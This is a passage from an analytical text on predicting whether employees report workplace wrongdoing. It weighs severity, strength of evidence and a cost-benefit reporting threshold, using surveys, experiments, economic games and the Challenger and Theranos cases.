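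Most of the field evidence comes from people who had already decided whether to report. An employee who suffered for reporting her supervisor has a reason to remember the matter as grave, since otherwise she suffered for nothing, while one who kept quiet has a reason to remember it as minor. The Board found in the 1992 survey that 37% of the reporters whose identity became known said they had experienced reprisal or a threat of it. If people remember matters this way, their answers could show a link between severity and reporting even if severity had no influence on the decision.

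The objection somewhat weakens the finding about costs, because an employee can easily exaggerate the value of a stolen drill. It weakens the differences between types of wrongdoing less, because she can't easily remember the theft as a danger to public health. It doesn't apply to the comparison of material with immaterial fraud, because the researchers set the size of the fraud before anyone decided whether to report it. Experiments in which participants rated the seriousness themselves are more vulnerable, since someone who has just said that she would report may rate the case as more serious to be consistent.

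Severe wrongdoing might also discourage reports by making retaliation worse. A manager who could go to prison has more reason to silence an employee than one who faces only a reprimand. One respondent to the 1992 survey explained that reporting a problem would have led to a serious charge against the employee involved and exposed poor oversight by several layers of management. He said he could not risk the effect on himself and his supervisor.

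Research is divided on whether the type of wrongdoing affects retaliation against those who report it. *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing*, a study of management accountants, found no relationship between the two, although the type was related to how serious the issue seemed. Earlier research had found that type did affect retaliation. The dispute matters less for a forecast, because reporting rates already reflect whatever fear the observers felt. Seventy-eight percent of those who saw a danger to the public reported it despite the risks. The forecast should still be lower when the wrongdoers are the observer's own bosses, because four of the studies that Nicholls and colleagues reviewed found people less willing to report wrongdoers who ranked above them.

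A more troubling limitation is that most of these studies concern harm that has already happened or is certain to happen. In the fraud experiment, the accounts are false in every version, and only the amount differs. But many of the most serious warning signs at work point to a disaster that probably won't happen. A 1 in 10 chance of killing one person and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a thousand both carry an expected 0.1 deaths, so an employee who multiplied the probability by the number of deaths would consider them equally severe. An employee who rounds small chances down to zero might report only the first, while one who dwells on the worst case might report only the second.

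There is some evidence that people do respond to risks. Kusyk and Schwartz found a moderate relationship between the probability of harm and ethical decisions. Federal employees also reported dangers to public health or safety at a high rate, and a danger is by definition a risk. But the federal survey had no question about how likely the harm was, and employees who named a danger presumably thought it was real. A vignette experiment could settle whether likelihood matters by varying the chance of an accident separately from the number of likely victims. Without such results, a forecast of reporting needs a much wider range for an improbable disaster than for a theft.

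### Adjusting the starting rate

The 1992 figures allow a rough adjustment for severity. People who saw a danger to the public reported it about 1.6 times as often as observers overall, and people who saw stolen property or misuse of office did so about 0.7 times as often. Multiplying the starting range of 30% to 50% by these ratios gives roughly 47% to 78% for a danger to the public and 21% to 35% for stolen property or misuse of office, which employees reported least. These rates apply only to people who have already concluded that something is wrong.

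The low ends of the ranges assume that severity makes the same proportional difference when the overall reporting rate is 30% as when it is 50%, which is a guess. Some of the gap between types of wrongdoing probably comes from how clear the wrongdoing was, how strong the proof was or what job the observer had, so a cautious forecaster might move only part of the way from the average toward these figures.

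To predict what a technician would do about a silent alarm, a forecaster needs to know how serious it looks before an explosion, when the danger is less obvious than it is afterwards. After asking people in similar jobs what they make of the sign, the forecaster can ask them what the worst outcome could be, how likely it is, and how soon it would happen. If they put the chance of a leak at one in a million, they will probably treat the alarm as minor, even if an engineer at headquarters puts it at one in fifty.

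## Judging how strong the evidence is

Two technicians may agree that a silent alarm is dangerous, but one has a copy of the control-room log while the other only heard about the alarm over lunch. The second is probably less likely to report it, because she is less sure that it happened and has less evidence to show anyone who doubts her.

### From rumor to documents

Evidence at a chemical plant like Ana's might take any of these forms, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

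- *Rumor.* A colleague says that somebody on the night shift switches alarms off.
- *Inference from a pattern.* A technician notices that the chlorine readings go flat between two and four in the morning, but only when one particular supervisor is on duty.
- *Direct sight.* She watches him do it.
- *Documents and other physical evidence.* She has the log, or a photograph of the panel.

Rumor is weak evidence partly because people change a story as they pass it on. Price and Kehn (2022), in *Potential Reporters of Suspected Child Maltreatment*, note that many teachers and doctors who suspect abuse tell a principal or a colleague rather than an investigator. Price and Kehn expect the story to become less accurate and less incriminating at each step. Most people are uncomfortable accusing someone of abuse, so they will tend to hear and repeat a version that doesn't require it.

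The order is only a rough guide. Two hundred nights of flat readings may be better evidence than one glimpse through a dirty window. A log is weak evidence of who was at the panel if the supervisors share a password.

Test results are hard to place on the list because they usually combine a document with an inference. The printout of a failed test is a document, and often a very good one, but an employee has to infer what the failure means for the next patient or rocket launch.

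### Believing it and proving it

Evidence first affects reporting by shaping what the observer believes. Price and Kehn describe a study by Toros and Tiirik, who asked 108 preschool teachers in Estonia how they recognize and report abuse. The teachers' confidence in their ability to detect abuse was a main factor in whether they would report it. One teacher thought many of her colleagues were "scared to report the child in need as we are scared to be wrong".

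People who think wrongdoing equally likely may still differ in whether they report it. *Mandated reporting thresholds for community professionals* surveyed 1,233 people legally required to report suspected child abuse, and they disagreed widely about how probable abuse must be before a suspicion counts as reasonable. Berthold, Jud and colleagues (2021), in *Reasonable suspicion in reporting child maltreatment*, attribute similar differences to vague legal wording. So knowing exactly how strong the evidence is isn't enough to predict whether a given observer will think it strong enough.

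The second effect is on other people, who have to decide whether to believe the observer. The same facts are often much weaker evidence for them. A *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Someone's odds on the claim after seeing the evidence should equal their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

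Suppose that Ana's plant manager thinks there is a 1% chance that a supervisor wrongly switched off an alarm last night, which is odds of 1 to 99. Ana tells him that she saw it happen. He knows that technicians sometimes make mistakes or hold grudges, and he guesses that he would be 20 times as likely to hear such a story if it were true as if it were false. His odds rise to 20 to 99, or about 17%, while Ana is practically certain because she was there.

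Ana now shows her manager the log. He thinks that such an entry is 50 times as likely if her story is true, and that any error in the log would be unrelated to any error by Ana. His odds that the story is true rise to 1,000 to 99, which raises the probability from about 17% to about 91%. The log hardly changes what Ana believes, but it greatly changes the response she can expect from her manager. An observer who expects her manager to think her story only 17% likely to be true may well decide to say nothing.

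Real managers should perhaps be less skeptical than this one. *Whistle-blowing to internal auditors*, a survey of 129 chief internal auditors at American manufacturing companies, found that 71% had received complaints in the previous two years and that 65% of the complaints proved true on investigation. The share of all suspicions that are correct may be lower, because employees with flimsy evidence may not have reported it.

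Observers can also weaken their own evidence by reporting anonymously to protect themselves. In *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*, 79 heads and deputy heads of internal audit read allegations of false financial reporting from named and anonymous sources, and found the anonymous reports significantly less credible. This makes sense, since nobody can ask an anonymous source what else she saw or whether she dislikes the accused. An employee without documents therefore faces a hard choice, because her name may be the best evidence she has, while an employee with documents loses much less credibility by withholding hers.

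### Experiments that vary the evidence

If evidence works in both of these ways, people who read about a well-documented fraud should be more willing to report it than people who read about a doubtful one. Accounting researchers have done much of the work on this, and the results are more complicated than that prediction. Gao and Brink's (2017) review of experiments, *Whistleblowing studies in accounting research*, lists the credibility of the evidence among the features of wrongdoing that these researchers have studied.

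In *The effect of evidence strength and internal rewards*, Brink, Lowe and Victoravich (2013) studied where employees would report fraud. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committees of public companies to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports, and the Dodd-Frank Act offers large payments to people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Some companies worried that these payments would draw employees away from the internal channel and considered offering their own rewards. The experiment varied whether the company offered such a reward and whether the evidence of fraud was weak or strong.

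Across conditions, people were more likely to say they would report internally than to the SEC. That fits the federal surveys, in which only a few percent of employees who observed wrongdoing reported it externally. When the evidence was weak, a company reward made people less willing to go to the SEC, but willingness to go to the SEC was highest when the evidence was strong and the company offered a reward.

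An employee with weak evidence may doubt that a regulator would take up the case, so a company that pays for tips may seem the better place to report. It is harder to explain why an internal reward would lead employees with strong evidence to go to the SEC, since one would expect it to encourage internal reporting. They may have taken the reward as a sign that their information was valuable and thought of the SEC's larger payments, or they may have planned to report to both. The experiment provides stronger evidence for the pattern than for any explanation of it.

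A forecaster can still use the pattern to predict that a company that pays for tips will probably hear about more of the doubtful cases before a regulator does, but that employees may take well-documented cases to the regulator anyway.

Brink, Eller and Gan (2015), in *Reporting Fraud*, varied both the strength of the evidence and whether other employees knew about the fraud in an experiment on managers' decisions to report it. When the evidence was strong, managers were more likely to report the fraud if they alone knew about it. This is the bystander effect that Latané and Darley studied in emergencies. There was no such effect when the evidence was weak.

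The managers' sense of personal responsibility accounted for the link between other people's knowledge and reporting. A manager who alone has strong proof can't pass the duty to anyone, but if five colleagues have the same proof, she can tell herself that one of them will deal with it. When the evidence is weak, she may feel little duty in the first place, so her colleagues' knowledge has less of it to reduce. Two opposite effects may also have canceled out, because colleagues who suspect the same thing make a doubtful case more believable but also make each person feel less responsible for reporting it.

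This seems to contradict the experiment by Robinson and colleagues, in which people were less willing to report a fraud when only they and the wrongdoer knew about it. Evidence strength may explain the difference. An observer who is the only witness and has no documents can expect the wrongdoer to deny everything, so being alone weakens her case. If she has documents, she doesn't need a second witness, and being alone mostly means that reporting is up to her. This explanation fits both experiments, though neither tested it directly.

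The bystander effect concerns each observer's chance of reporting, but a forecaster usually wants the chance that anyone reports. These chances can move in opposite directions. Suppose a manager who alone has proof of wrongdoing reports it 60% of the time, and each of ten managers who share the proof reports it 20% of the time. If the ten decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But they probably don't decide independently, because people who share a secret at work tend to talk about it and may all settle on the same excuse for not reporting. If all ten always reached the same decision, the chance that anyone reports would be only 20%.

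### A coach who overhears a conversation

In more recent experiments, Price and Kehn asked people to imagine coaching a children's soccer team and overhearing an eight-year-old say that he goes to a bar at night to look for his father. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to contact social services, the police and the father himself. The first experiment had 444 students, and the second had 416 American adults recruited online.

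The researchers varied what happened when the coach tried to talk to the boy. At the lowest level of evidence, the boy refused to discuss it. At the middle level, the coach also learned that the boy's father forgets to pick him up, and at the highest level that the boy has to sleep outside on the porch as a punishment. They had tried five levels in a pilot study and kept the three that seemed to form the clearest order. They also varied whether the story drew attention to what might happen to the boy, to the embarrassment a report might cause his father, or to neither.

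In the second experiment, the average likelihood of contacting social services was about 7.0 at the lowest level of evidence, 7.7 at the middle level and 7.9 at the highest. The rise is statistically significant but not large, at roughly a third of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen participant from the highest level would give a higher rating than one from the lowest about 60% of the time. In the first experiment, the averages were 8.3, 9.2 and 8.4, so participants were barely more likely to report with the strongest evidence than with the weakest.

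The amount of evidence made no significant difference to contacting the police in either experiment, but drawing attention to the boy did. In the second experiment, it also raised the rating for social services to 8.2, compared with 7.1 when the story drew attention to the father. That difference is slightly larger than the one between the ratings with the most and the least evidence.

One of the published averages can't be right as reported. A group of 49 students has a mean of 10.00 and a standard deviation of 2.12 on a scale that stops at 10, but the mean could be 10 only if everyone answered 10, and then the standard deviation would be zero. The researchers may have coded the answers from 1 to 11, which would raise all the averages by one point without changing the differences between them.

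A larger problem is that the added evidence consisted of new facts about how badly the father behaved. Learning that the boy sleeps on the porch makes it easier to believe he is in danger, but it also means he is in more danger, so severity probably explains some of the effect. This may also help explain the flat result in the first experiment, where the version that drew attention to the boy already had him sleeping on the porch, whatever the level of evidence.

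The participants also had nothing at risk comparable to an employee's job, and they were thinking about a child. As in the accounting studies, people responded to evidence, but the experiments don't suggest that the response is large. The experiments also support the finding about responsibility. In the pilot study, participants felt significantly less responsible for the boy's well-being when he refused to talk than at most of the higher levels of evidence.

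### Evidence in real workplaces

Field studies also link stronger evidence to reporting. In a 1985 analysis, Miceli and Near found that convincing evidence, the seriousness of the wrongdoing and whether it directly affected the observer all predicted reporting. The third predictor could partly reflect stronger evidence, since an employee who is unfairly dismissed has the dismissal letter, while a colleague has only heard about it.

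In *When do people whistle-blow?*, Fradera (2012) calls later results equivocal. He describes a survey by Miceli, Near and two colleagues that drew 3,288 replies from military and civilian employees of a military base. The researchers suspected that earlier studies had measured evidence too narrowly, so they built one index from several questions, including whether observers had physical evidence and whether they found the evidence convincing. People who scored higher on this index were more likely to report.

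The index may have worked because it combines belief and physical evidence, but this also means it can't separate them. Without the log, Ana would score high on belief and low on physical evidence, while a clerk who has copied a contract that puzzles him would score the reverse. The index could give them the same score, though they would probably behave quite differently.

Internal auditors seem to be an exception. Miceli, Near and Schwenk (1991), in *Who Blows the Whistle and Why?*, surveyed 653 directors of internal auditing who believed they had observed wrongdoing. The directors were less likely to report it when they didn't feel that morality or their job required them to, rated their own performance as below average, or worked in a highly bureaucratic organization. The researchers don't name strength of evidence among the main predictors, though this doesn't show that it made no difference.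 It may well matter less to auditors because they can usually search the books for more evidence, while most employees have only what they happened to see.

The directors were also more likely to report to an outside agency when few other people had observed the wrongdoing. One would expect this from the 2015 experiment by Brink and colleagues if auditors tend to have strong evidence.

Evidence can be a result of the decision to report as well as a cause, which weakens all of these surveys. An employee who has decided to report starts saving emails and writing down dates. If a researcher questions her a year later, she will have much better evidence than a colleague who let the matter go, even if the two started with the same evidence. The experiments avoid this problem, so agreement between the surveys and the experiments is stronger evidence than either alone.

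### How far to move the estimate

The starting rate of 30% to 50% already reflects fairly good evidence, because the Board told employees to leave out rumors. A forecaster therefore shouldn't raise the estimate just because the observer saw the wrongdoing happen. More often, the forecaster will need to lower it because the observer has only inferred the wrongdoing from a pattern.

None of the studies gives a ratio for strength of evidence like those the 1992 survey gives for severity. Since the measured effects look moderate at best, a forecaster might use the lower half of the range, 30% to 40%, for an observer who relies on inference, and a lower figure for one who has only heard a rumor. These figures are guesses. It also helps to find out whether the observer could easily get more evidence, because a nurse who can look up the patient's chart won't have to rely on inference for long.

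The adjustment is hardest when the evidence is a test result or a probability, because the experiments and surveys are mostly about acts that either happened or didn't. Two well-documented cases show some of what can happen.

### Challenger, January 1986

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reconstructs what engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster motors, knew the night before the launch.

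The engineers knew Challenger's O-rings would be at about 29°F at launch. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, a year earlier. When engineers took those boosters apart, they found black soot beyond the first O-ring in two of the joints, which meant gas had got past it. Laboratory tests also suggested that cold rubber was slow to spring back. At 75°F, an O-ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

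There was evidence on the other side. Gas had also got past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F, and another set of bench tests had found no leak at 30°F. No shuttle had flown at close to 29°F, so any prediction had to extrapolate 24 degrees below the coldest earlier launch.

The engineers had been studying the problem for months, but the forecast gave them a deadline. That evening they told NASA's managers on a conference call that the shuttle shouldn't launch below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, objected that the data didn't support this limit. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's specialist on the seals, couldn't quantify the risk and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and sent NASA a recommendation to launch, saying the temperature data were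 inconclusive.

Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had been expected "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Normally a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly. This reversal matters when the evidence is a probability. If the data had justified a 10% chance of disaster, for example, nobody could have proved that the launch was safe or that it was unsafe, so whichever side had to supply the proof would have lost the argument.

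The engineers who opposed launching Challenger could have made a stronger case from records they already had. Their charts the night before the launch focused on flights with damage. The Rogers Commission later plotted the undamaged flights too, and found heat damage to the O-rings on all four flights launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty launched at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

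Even this wouldn't have met the standard that Boisjoly described. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) used only data from before the accident and estimated a probability of at least 13% that the seals would fail catastrophically at 31°F. A 13% chance of killing the crew is a strong reason to wait for warmer weather, but someone who wanted proof that the shuttle would be lost could have replied that the launch would probably succeed.

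Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch and kept arguing with the NASA managers there. But according to the commission, the officials who made the final decision never learned that Thiokol had first advised against launching or that its engineers still objected.

Accounts differ on why the engineers failed. The commission emphasized flawed decision-making, and thought that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) argued that the managers mostly followed NASA's usual rules. Those rules required quantitative evidence, and after years of flights with minor damage, everyone had come to regard such damage as acceptable. If she is right, ordinary, conscientious managers might reject the same evidence again. On either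 account, the engineers were willing to report, so a forecast based only on their willingness would not have predicted that their warning would fail.

### Theranos, 2013 to 2016

Theranos was a California company that sold blood tests it claimed needed only a few drops from a finger. In *Bad Blood* (2018), John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company, describes what two of its youngest employees saw. Erika Cheung worked in the laboratory and ran quality checks, in which a machine measures a sample whose contents the staff already know. The company's own machines often failed these checks. She saw colleagues discard results that didn't fit until the machine passed.

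Tyler Shultz saw a similar problem in the company's study of its syphilis test. Of the 66 samples known to be positive, the machines detected 65% on the first run and 80% on the second, but the company's report claimed 95%. The 95% confidence interval for the first result is about 53% to 76%, so bad luck can't plausibly explain the gap. This was much better evidence than the *Challenger* engineers had, because the staff knew the right answers in advance and could run the test again, whereas nobody could try out a launch at 29°F.

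Better evidence still did little to help them inside the company. Shultz took his concerns to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, in April 2014. Sunny Balwani, the company's president, replied with an angry email that dismissed the concerns as ignorant, and Shultz resigned. Cheung complained to Balwani, also without success, and left at about the same time. Even Shultz's grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, who sat on the company's board, believed Holmes.

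Both also turned to regulators. Before he resigned, Shultz wrote under a false name to the New York State health department and described how the company handled proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends a laboratory samples to check its accuracy. An official replied that such conduct would amount to cheating. Shultz already had enough evidence of what had happened, and the reply removed his doubt about whether it was wrong.

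Cheung wrote to the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, in September 2015. Almost a year and a half had passed since she left Theranos, and her evidence can't have improved much in that time. But by then Carreyrou had started asking questions, which gave her reason to think someone would listen, and the company's lawyers had sent her a threatening letter. Federal inspectors examined the laboratory that autumn. In January 2016 the agency announced that they had found problems that put patients in immediate jeopardy, and Theranos later voided two years of results from its machines.

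Cheung only had to make her case believable enough for the agency to send inspectors, who could then demand the records themselves. NASA's managers had one night and treated the engineers' presentation as all the evidence there was. How much proof an observer needs therefore depends on who hears the report. A recipient with the time and power to investigate can work from a good lead, but one who must decide on the spot may reject anything less than proof. Recipients with the power to investigate may also have strong reasons not to, as Holmes and Balwani did.

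### Warnings that nobody remembers

*Challenger* and Theranos are poor guides to how often employees report doubtful test results, because people still study them only because they ended badly. We rarely hear about a laboratory worker who reports failed quality checks that turn out to come from a spoiled batch of chemicals, or one who says nothing because she correctly thinks the failures are harmless. Without cases like these, we can't calculate a reporting rate or tell how often a doubtful test result deserves a report.

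Knowing the outcome also makes the early evidence look stronger than it was. Soot beyond an O-ring now looks like a clear warning of the *Challenger* disaster. But shuttles had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last flight, and every crew had returned safely, even though seven of those flights had damaged O-rings. An engineer who had tried to stop the cold launch of January 1985 would have had a good argument, but that shuttle landed safely.

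## Combining clarity, severity and evidence into one estimate

An engineer who wanted to stop the cold launch of January 1985 would have had to weigh a small chance of saving the crew against a much larger chance of delaying the launch for nothing. An observer who sees doubtful signs is usually in a similar position. Whether reporting seems worthwhile depends on how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and whether anyone would act on the report. A short calculation shows how these three factors trade off.

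### When a report is worth its cost

The calculation is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It uses five quantities:

- *p* is the observer's probability that the danger or wrongdoing is real.
- *B* is the value to her of having it corrected.
- *e* is the chance that her report corrects it, if it is real.
- *C* is what reporting costs her in any case, such as time, stress and her boss's goodwill.
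- *F* is the added cost if the alarm turns out to be false.

If the danger is real, she can expect to gain eB − C by reporting. If it isn't, she loses C + F. So reporting pays when

p(eB − C) − (1 − p)(C + F) > 0,

which rearranges to

p > (C + F) / (eB + F).

The right-hand side is her *reporting threshold*, the lowest probability at which reporting seems worthwhile to her. The units of B, C and F don't matter, because doubling all three leaves the threshold unchanged. Here are some thresholds for C = 3 and F = 4.

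| Value of correction (B) | Chance that a report works (e) | eB | Reporting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2 | none, since reporting never pays |

When the matter is fairly minor, the observer should report only if it is at least 50% likely to be real. When it is ten times as grave, a 7% chance is enough, so great severity can in principle make up for weak evidence. But if the chance that a report works falls to a tenth, she again needs to be 50% sure, even though the matter is grave. In the last row, she should not report even if the danger is certain, because her expected gain is 2 and she would lose 3 by reporting.

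Severity enters the rule through B. Ambiguity and weak evidence both lower p, but evidence also affects e, because other people have to believe the observer before they act. Ana's manager, for example, thought her story was 17% likely to be true before he saw the log and 91% likely afterwards. If we use his belief as a rough estimate of e and set B to 20, the log lowers the threshold for p from 0.95 to 0.32. Ana is practically certain of what she saw, so she would report either way. A colleague who is 80% sure would report only with the log, even if it didn't make him any surer.

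*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) uses a condition of the same form in a theoretical model of Britain's National Health Service, which doesn't draw on data. An employee reports only if the chance that managers uphold the report exceeds (P + c) / (B + P), where c is the cost of reporting and P is the punishment if managers reject the report. The main difference from the simple rule is that managers may reject a true report, in which case the employee is still punished. Suppose B is 20, managers uphold half of all true reports and no false ones, and the costs are as before. The simple rule gives a threshold of 0.50, and Ercole's condition raises it to 0.58.

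### Laboratory games with false reports

Economic games can test whether people behave roughly like this. For *The Effects of Investigative Sanctioning Systems on Wrongdoing, Reporting, and Helping*, Chui and Grieder had 384 students in Switzerland play one in groups of three. Each player started with 100 points, which were worth money. The first player could take 60 points from the second and keep 40 of them. The second could then pay 15 points to accuse the first, truthfully or not. The third, a bystander, saw a computer message that was right 80% of the time about whether the first player had taken the points, and could pay 5 points to support the accusation.

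Support triggered an investigation, which was right 55%, 85% or 100% of the time, depending on the session. A conviction left the accused with 40 points and gave the accuser 55 in compensation.

| Accuracy of the investigation | Victims who reported | Bystanders who supported a report when the message agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 77% | 55% |
| 85% | 79% | 62% |
| 100% | 89% | 75% |

The victims knew whether they had been robbed, so their p was 1 and only e varied. Judging by how often bystanders helped, a truthful report roughly broke even under the weakest system and gained about 20 points under the strongest. Yet reporting rose by only 12 percentage points, a marginally significant difference. In a second study, with 360 students, reporting rose from 76% to 80%, which could easily be chance. Victims seem to have cared less about e than the rule would predict if they wanted only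 money. Many probably wanted the thief punished, or simply wanted to object.

The bystanders are a better model of an employee who has seen an ambiguous sign of wrongdoing, because they could never be sure that the accusation was true. They had no money to gain, but more of them helped when the investigation was more accurate, and the difference between the weakest and strongest systems was significant in both studies. This fits the rule but doesn't isolate the effect of e. A more accurate investigation is also less likely to convict an innocent player, which makes a mistake less harmful. Victims also made fewer false accusations under the strongest system, so each accusation was more believable.

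Some of the students played a version with no investigation, in which a bystander's support directly punished the accused. In this version 94% of victims reported, significantly more than under the weakest system. Chui and Grieder suggest that people take matters into their own hands when there is no system to rely on. A simpler explanation may be that support always led to punishment, since there was no investigation that could reach the wrong result.

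Accusers in this game lost 15 points whether the accusation was true or false, so F was zero. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) used a game in which acting on a false report led to a loss. An employer could break a rule, an employee could report it, and a prosecutor decided whether to investigate. Compared with doing nothing, the prosecutor lost 20 points by investigating an innocent employer and gained 10 by uncovering a violation. Investigating was therefore worthwhile only if the report was more than two-thirds likely to be true. The reporter's e depends on whether he thinks the case meets this threshold, which is separate from his own.

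Employers could fire employees who reported, except in sessions where a report protected the employee from dismissal. Averaged over more and less productive employees, protection raised the reporting of real violations from about 70% to 93%. It also raised the reporting of violations that hadn't happened from about 19% to 60%, since an employee who expected to be fired could save her job with a false claim. Without protection, employees were about 3.8 times as likely to report when their employer had broken the rule as when it hadn't. With protection, they were about 1.6 times as likely.

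Protection also made prosecutors more skeptical. They investigated 93% of reports without it and 65% with it, and Mechtenberg and colleagues concluded from further versions of the game that false claims couldn't fully explain the drop. In the rule, protection lowered both C and e. Suppose B is 10, F is 4 and protection cuts C from 3 to 1. The threshold would fall from 0.53 to 0.38 if prosecutors kept investigating 93% of reports, but only to 0.48 if they investigated 65%. A forecaster who accounts for the protection but not the skepticism will therefore expect too many reports.

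A low e can apparently stop reporting almost entirely. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes an experiment in which almost nobody reported misconduct when it was not properly punished, but people did report it when the punishment was severe and certain. This effect is far bigger than the one in Chui and Grieder's game, possibly because even the weakest system in that game convicted thieves more than half the time, so reporting was never hopeless.

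### Small chances of great harm

At a threshold of 0.07, an observer should report some dangers that are probably not real. Whether people do so depends partly on how they perceive small probabilities. According to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory of how people choose under risk, people are much more sensitive to changes in probability near 0% and 100% than to changes in the middle.

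Chui and Grieder chose their three accuracy levels with this in mind, and the bystanders' behavior fits it. Raising accuracy by 30 points, from 55% to 85%, increased support by about 6 points. Raising it another 15 points, to 100%, increased support by more than 13, although this second increase was only marginally significant. An observer may therefore respond much more to a guaranteed investigation than to a higher chance of an investigation.

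If people are also very sensitive to changes near zero, the step from "impossible" to "a 2% chance" will feel large, and they may report remote disasters more readily than the rule predicts. This inference is shaky because prospect theory rests mainly on choices between gambles with stated odds. An employee usually has to guess the odds, and she may guess that a remote disaster won't happen. The games described here can't settle this because none includes a rare and very large harm.

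### Compensation or gates

The rule is a *compensation* view, in which enough of one property makes up for too little of another. On the rival view, the three properties work as *gates*, and the observer reports only if the matter seems clear enough, serious enough and well enough proven. If a 5% chance of wrongdoing is too low to pass the evidence gate, the observer would not report it, whether the possible harm is a thousand deaths or a petty theft.

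Some evidence favors gates. *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (Baumann and Friehe, 2015) describes a game in which one player could take money from another and a third party, unsure what had happened, could punish the taker. The quality of the evidence affected how often third parties punished, but the amount of harm didn't. Similarly, a judge shouldn't convict on weaker evidence just because the crime is worse. But someone who reports a suspicion is asking others to look into it, and may feel entitled to do that on much weaker evidence than they would need to punish someone.

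People sometimes even punish others without good evidence. In *Punishment despite Reasonable Doubt*, an experiment on contributions to a common pool, players were very willing to punish others despite unreliable information about what they had contributed. The players may have been less careful than Baumann and Friehe's third parties because they had a stake in the pool. If so, an employee harmed by the wrongdoing may need less proof before reporting it than one who only witnesses it.

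Nurses' accounts of medical errors look like a gate for severity, but ordinary weighing can produce the same pattern. In *Patient Safety Culture*, a study of hospital nurses, 82% said they had reported no incident in the past year, and nurses explained that they don't report mistakes with mild or no consequences. They also complained that the form was complex and that they had no time to fill it in. Under the compensation rule, if eB is smaller than the burden of filling in the form, reporting isn't worthwhile even when the nurse is certain that the error occurred.

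*The Impact of Financial Incentives and Perceptions of Seriousness on Whistleblowing Intention*, an experiment by Andon, Free and colleagues, found that a financial reward mattered less to accountants who thought the fraud was serious. This suggests that severity and money can substitute for each other. Whether severity can also substitute for proof is a separate question. The *Challenger* engineers objected to a launch they couldn't prove was unsafe, probably because lives were at stake, but this is only one famous case.

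The best test would vary severity and evidence strength independently, but such an experiment is hard to find. Researchers have varied evidence strength together with rewards or, in the case of Brink and colleagues, with whether coworkers know, but these designs hold severity constant. The two views imply opposite results for the missing experiment. In the table below, weak evidence means p = 0.2 and strong evidence means p = 0.8. A minor matter has B = 10 and a grave one has B = 100. C and F are 3 and 4 as before, and a report always works. The gates are at p = 0.5 and B = 50.

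| Case | Compensation | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, weak evidence | Silence | Silence |
| Minor, strong evidence | Report | Silence |
| Grave, weak evidence | Report | Silence |
| Grave, strong evidence | Report | Report |

Greater severity changes the decision only when the evidence is weak if the properties compensate for one another, and only when the evidence is strong if each must reach a minimum level. Because people have different thresholds, researchers would see differences in reporting rates rather than everyone changing their decision at the same point, but the pattern should still be visible. They would need to test several levels of each property, because both views predict silence when the evidence is extremely weak. They would also have to tell participants how likely the recipient is to act. Otherwise participants may assume that a more serious matter will get more attention,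 and severity would then change e as well as B.

Until someone runs that experiment, a mixture seems most plausible. Clarity is probably closer to a precondition than severity or evidence is, because an employee who sees nothing wrong never considers whether to report. Among employees who do see a problem, severity and evidence probably compensate for each other to some extent.

### One forecast from start to finish

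Suppose technicians at Ana's plant notice that the chlorine readings go flat on certain nights. A forecaster describes this to twenty people in similar jobs, and ten call it dangerous, so the clarity share is 50%. The technicians have only inferred that somebody is switching off the alarm, which suggests using the lower half of the starting range, or 30% to 40%. A danger to health or safety multiplies this by about 1.6, to roughly 47% to 62%. Multiplying by the clarity share gives a reporting rate of about 23% to 31%.

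This arithmetic assumes that severity raises reporting by the same proportion whatever the evidence, a compromise between the two views. A forecaster who thinks severity matters only once the evidence is strong enough should go below 23%, because the evidence here is weak. One who thinks severity can make up for weak evidence might go somewhat above 31%. With a panel of only twenty, the real uncertainty is much wider.

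### How the estimate goes wrong

It is easy to count severity twice. If people call the flat readings dangerous mainly because chlorine kills, severity has already raised the clarity share, so also multiplying by the full 1.6 probably overstates its effect.

The same mistake is harder to spot with the likelihood of harm, which can go into either p or B. Suppose a technician is certain that a valve is of a type that fails one time in a hundred, and she would value preventing a failure at 1,000. The danger is real, so p is 1, and removing it is worth 1% of 1,000, or 10. If a report is sure to work and its drawbacks for her total 3, she gains 7 overall by making it. A forecaster who sets B at 10 but also sets p at 0.01 has counted the 1% twice. With F at 4, he would calculate a loss of about 7 and wrongly predict that she will stay silent.

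This mistake reflects a real difficulty. If the company ignores her warning and the valve holds, or replaces it and finds no crack, her colleagues may call the warning a false alarm even though she was right about the odds, and she will probably incur F for a correct report. If the chance of incurring F is 99%, her expected gain falls from 7 to about 3, and a somewhat larger personal loss from reporting would keep her quiet.

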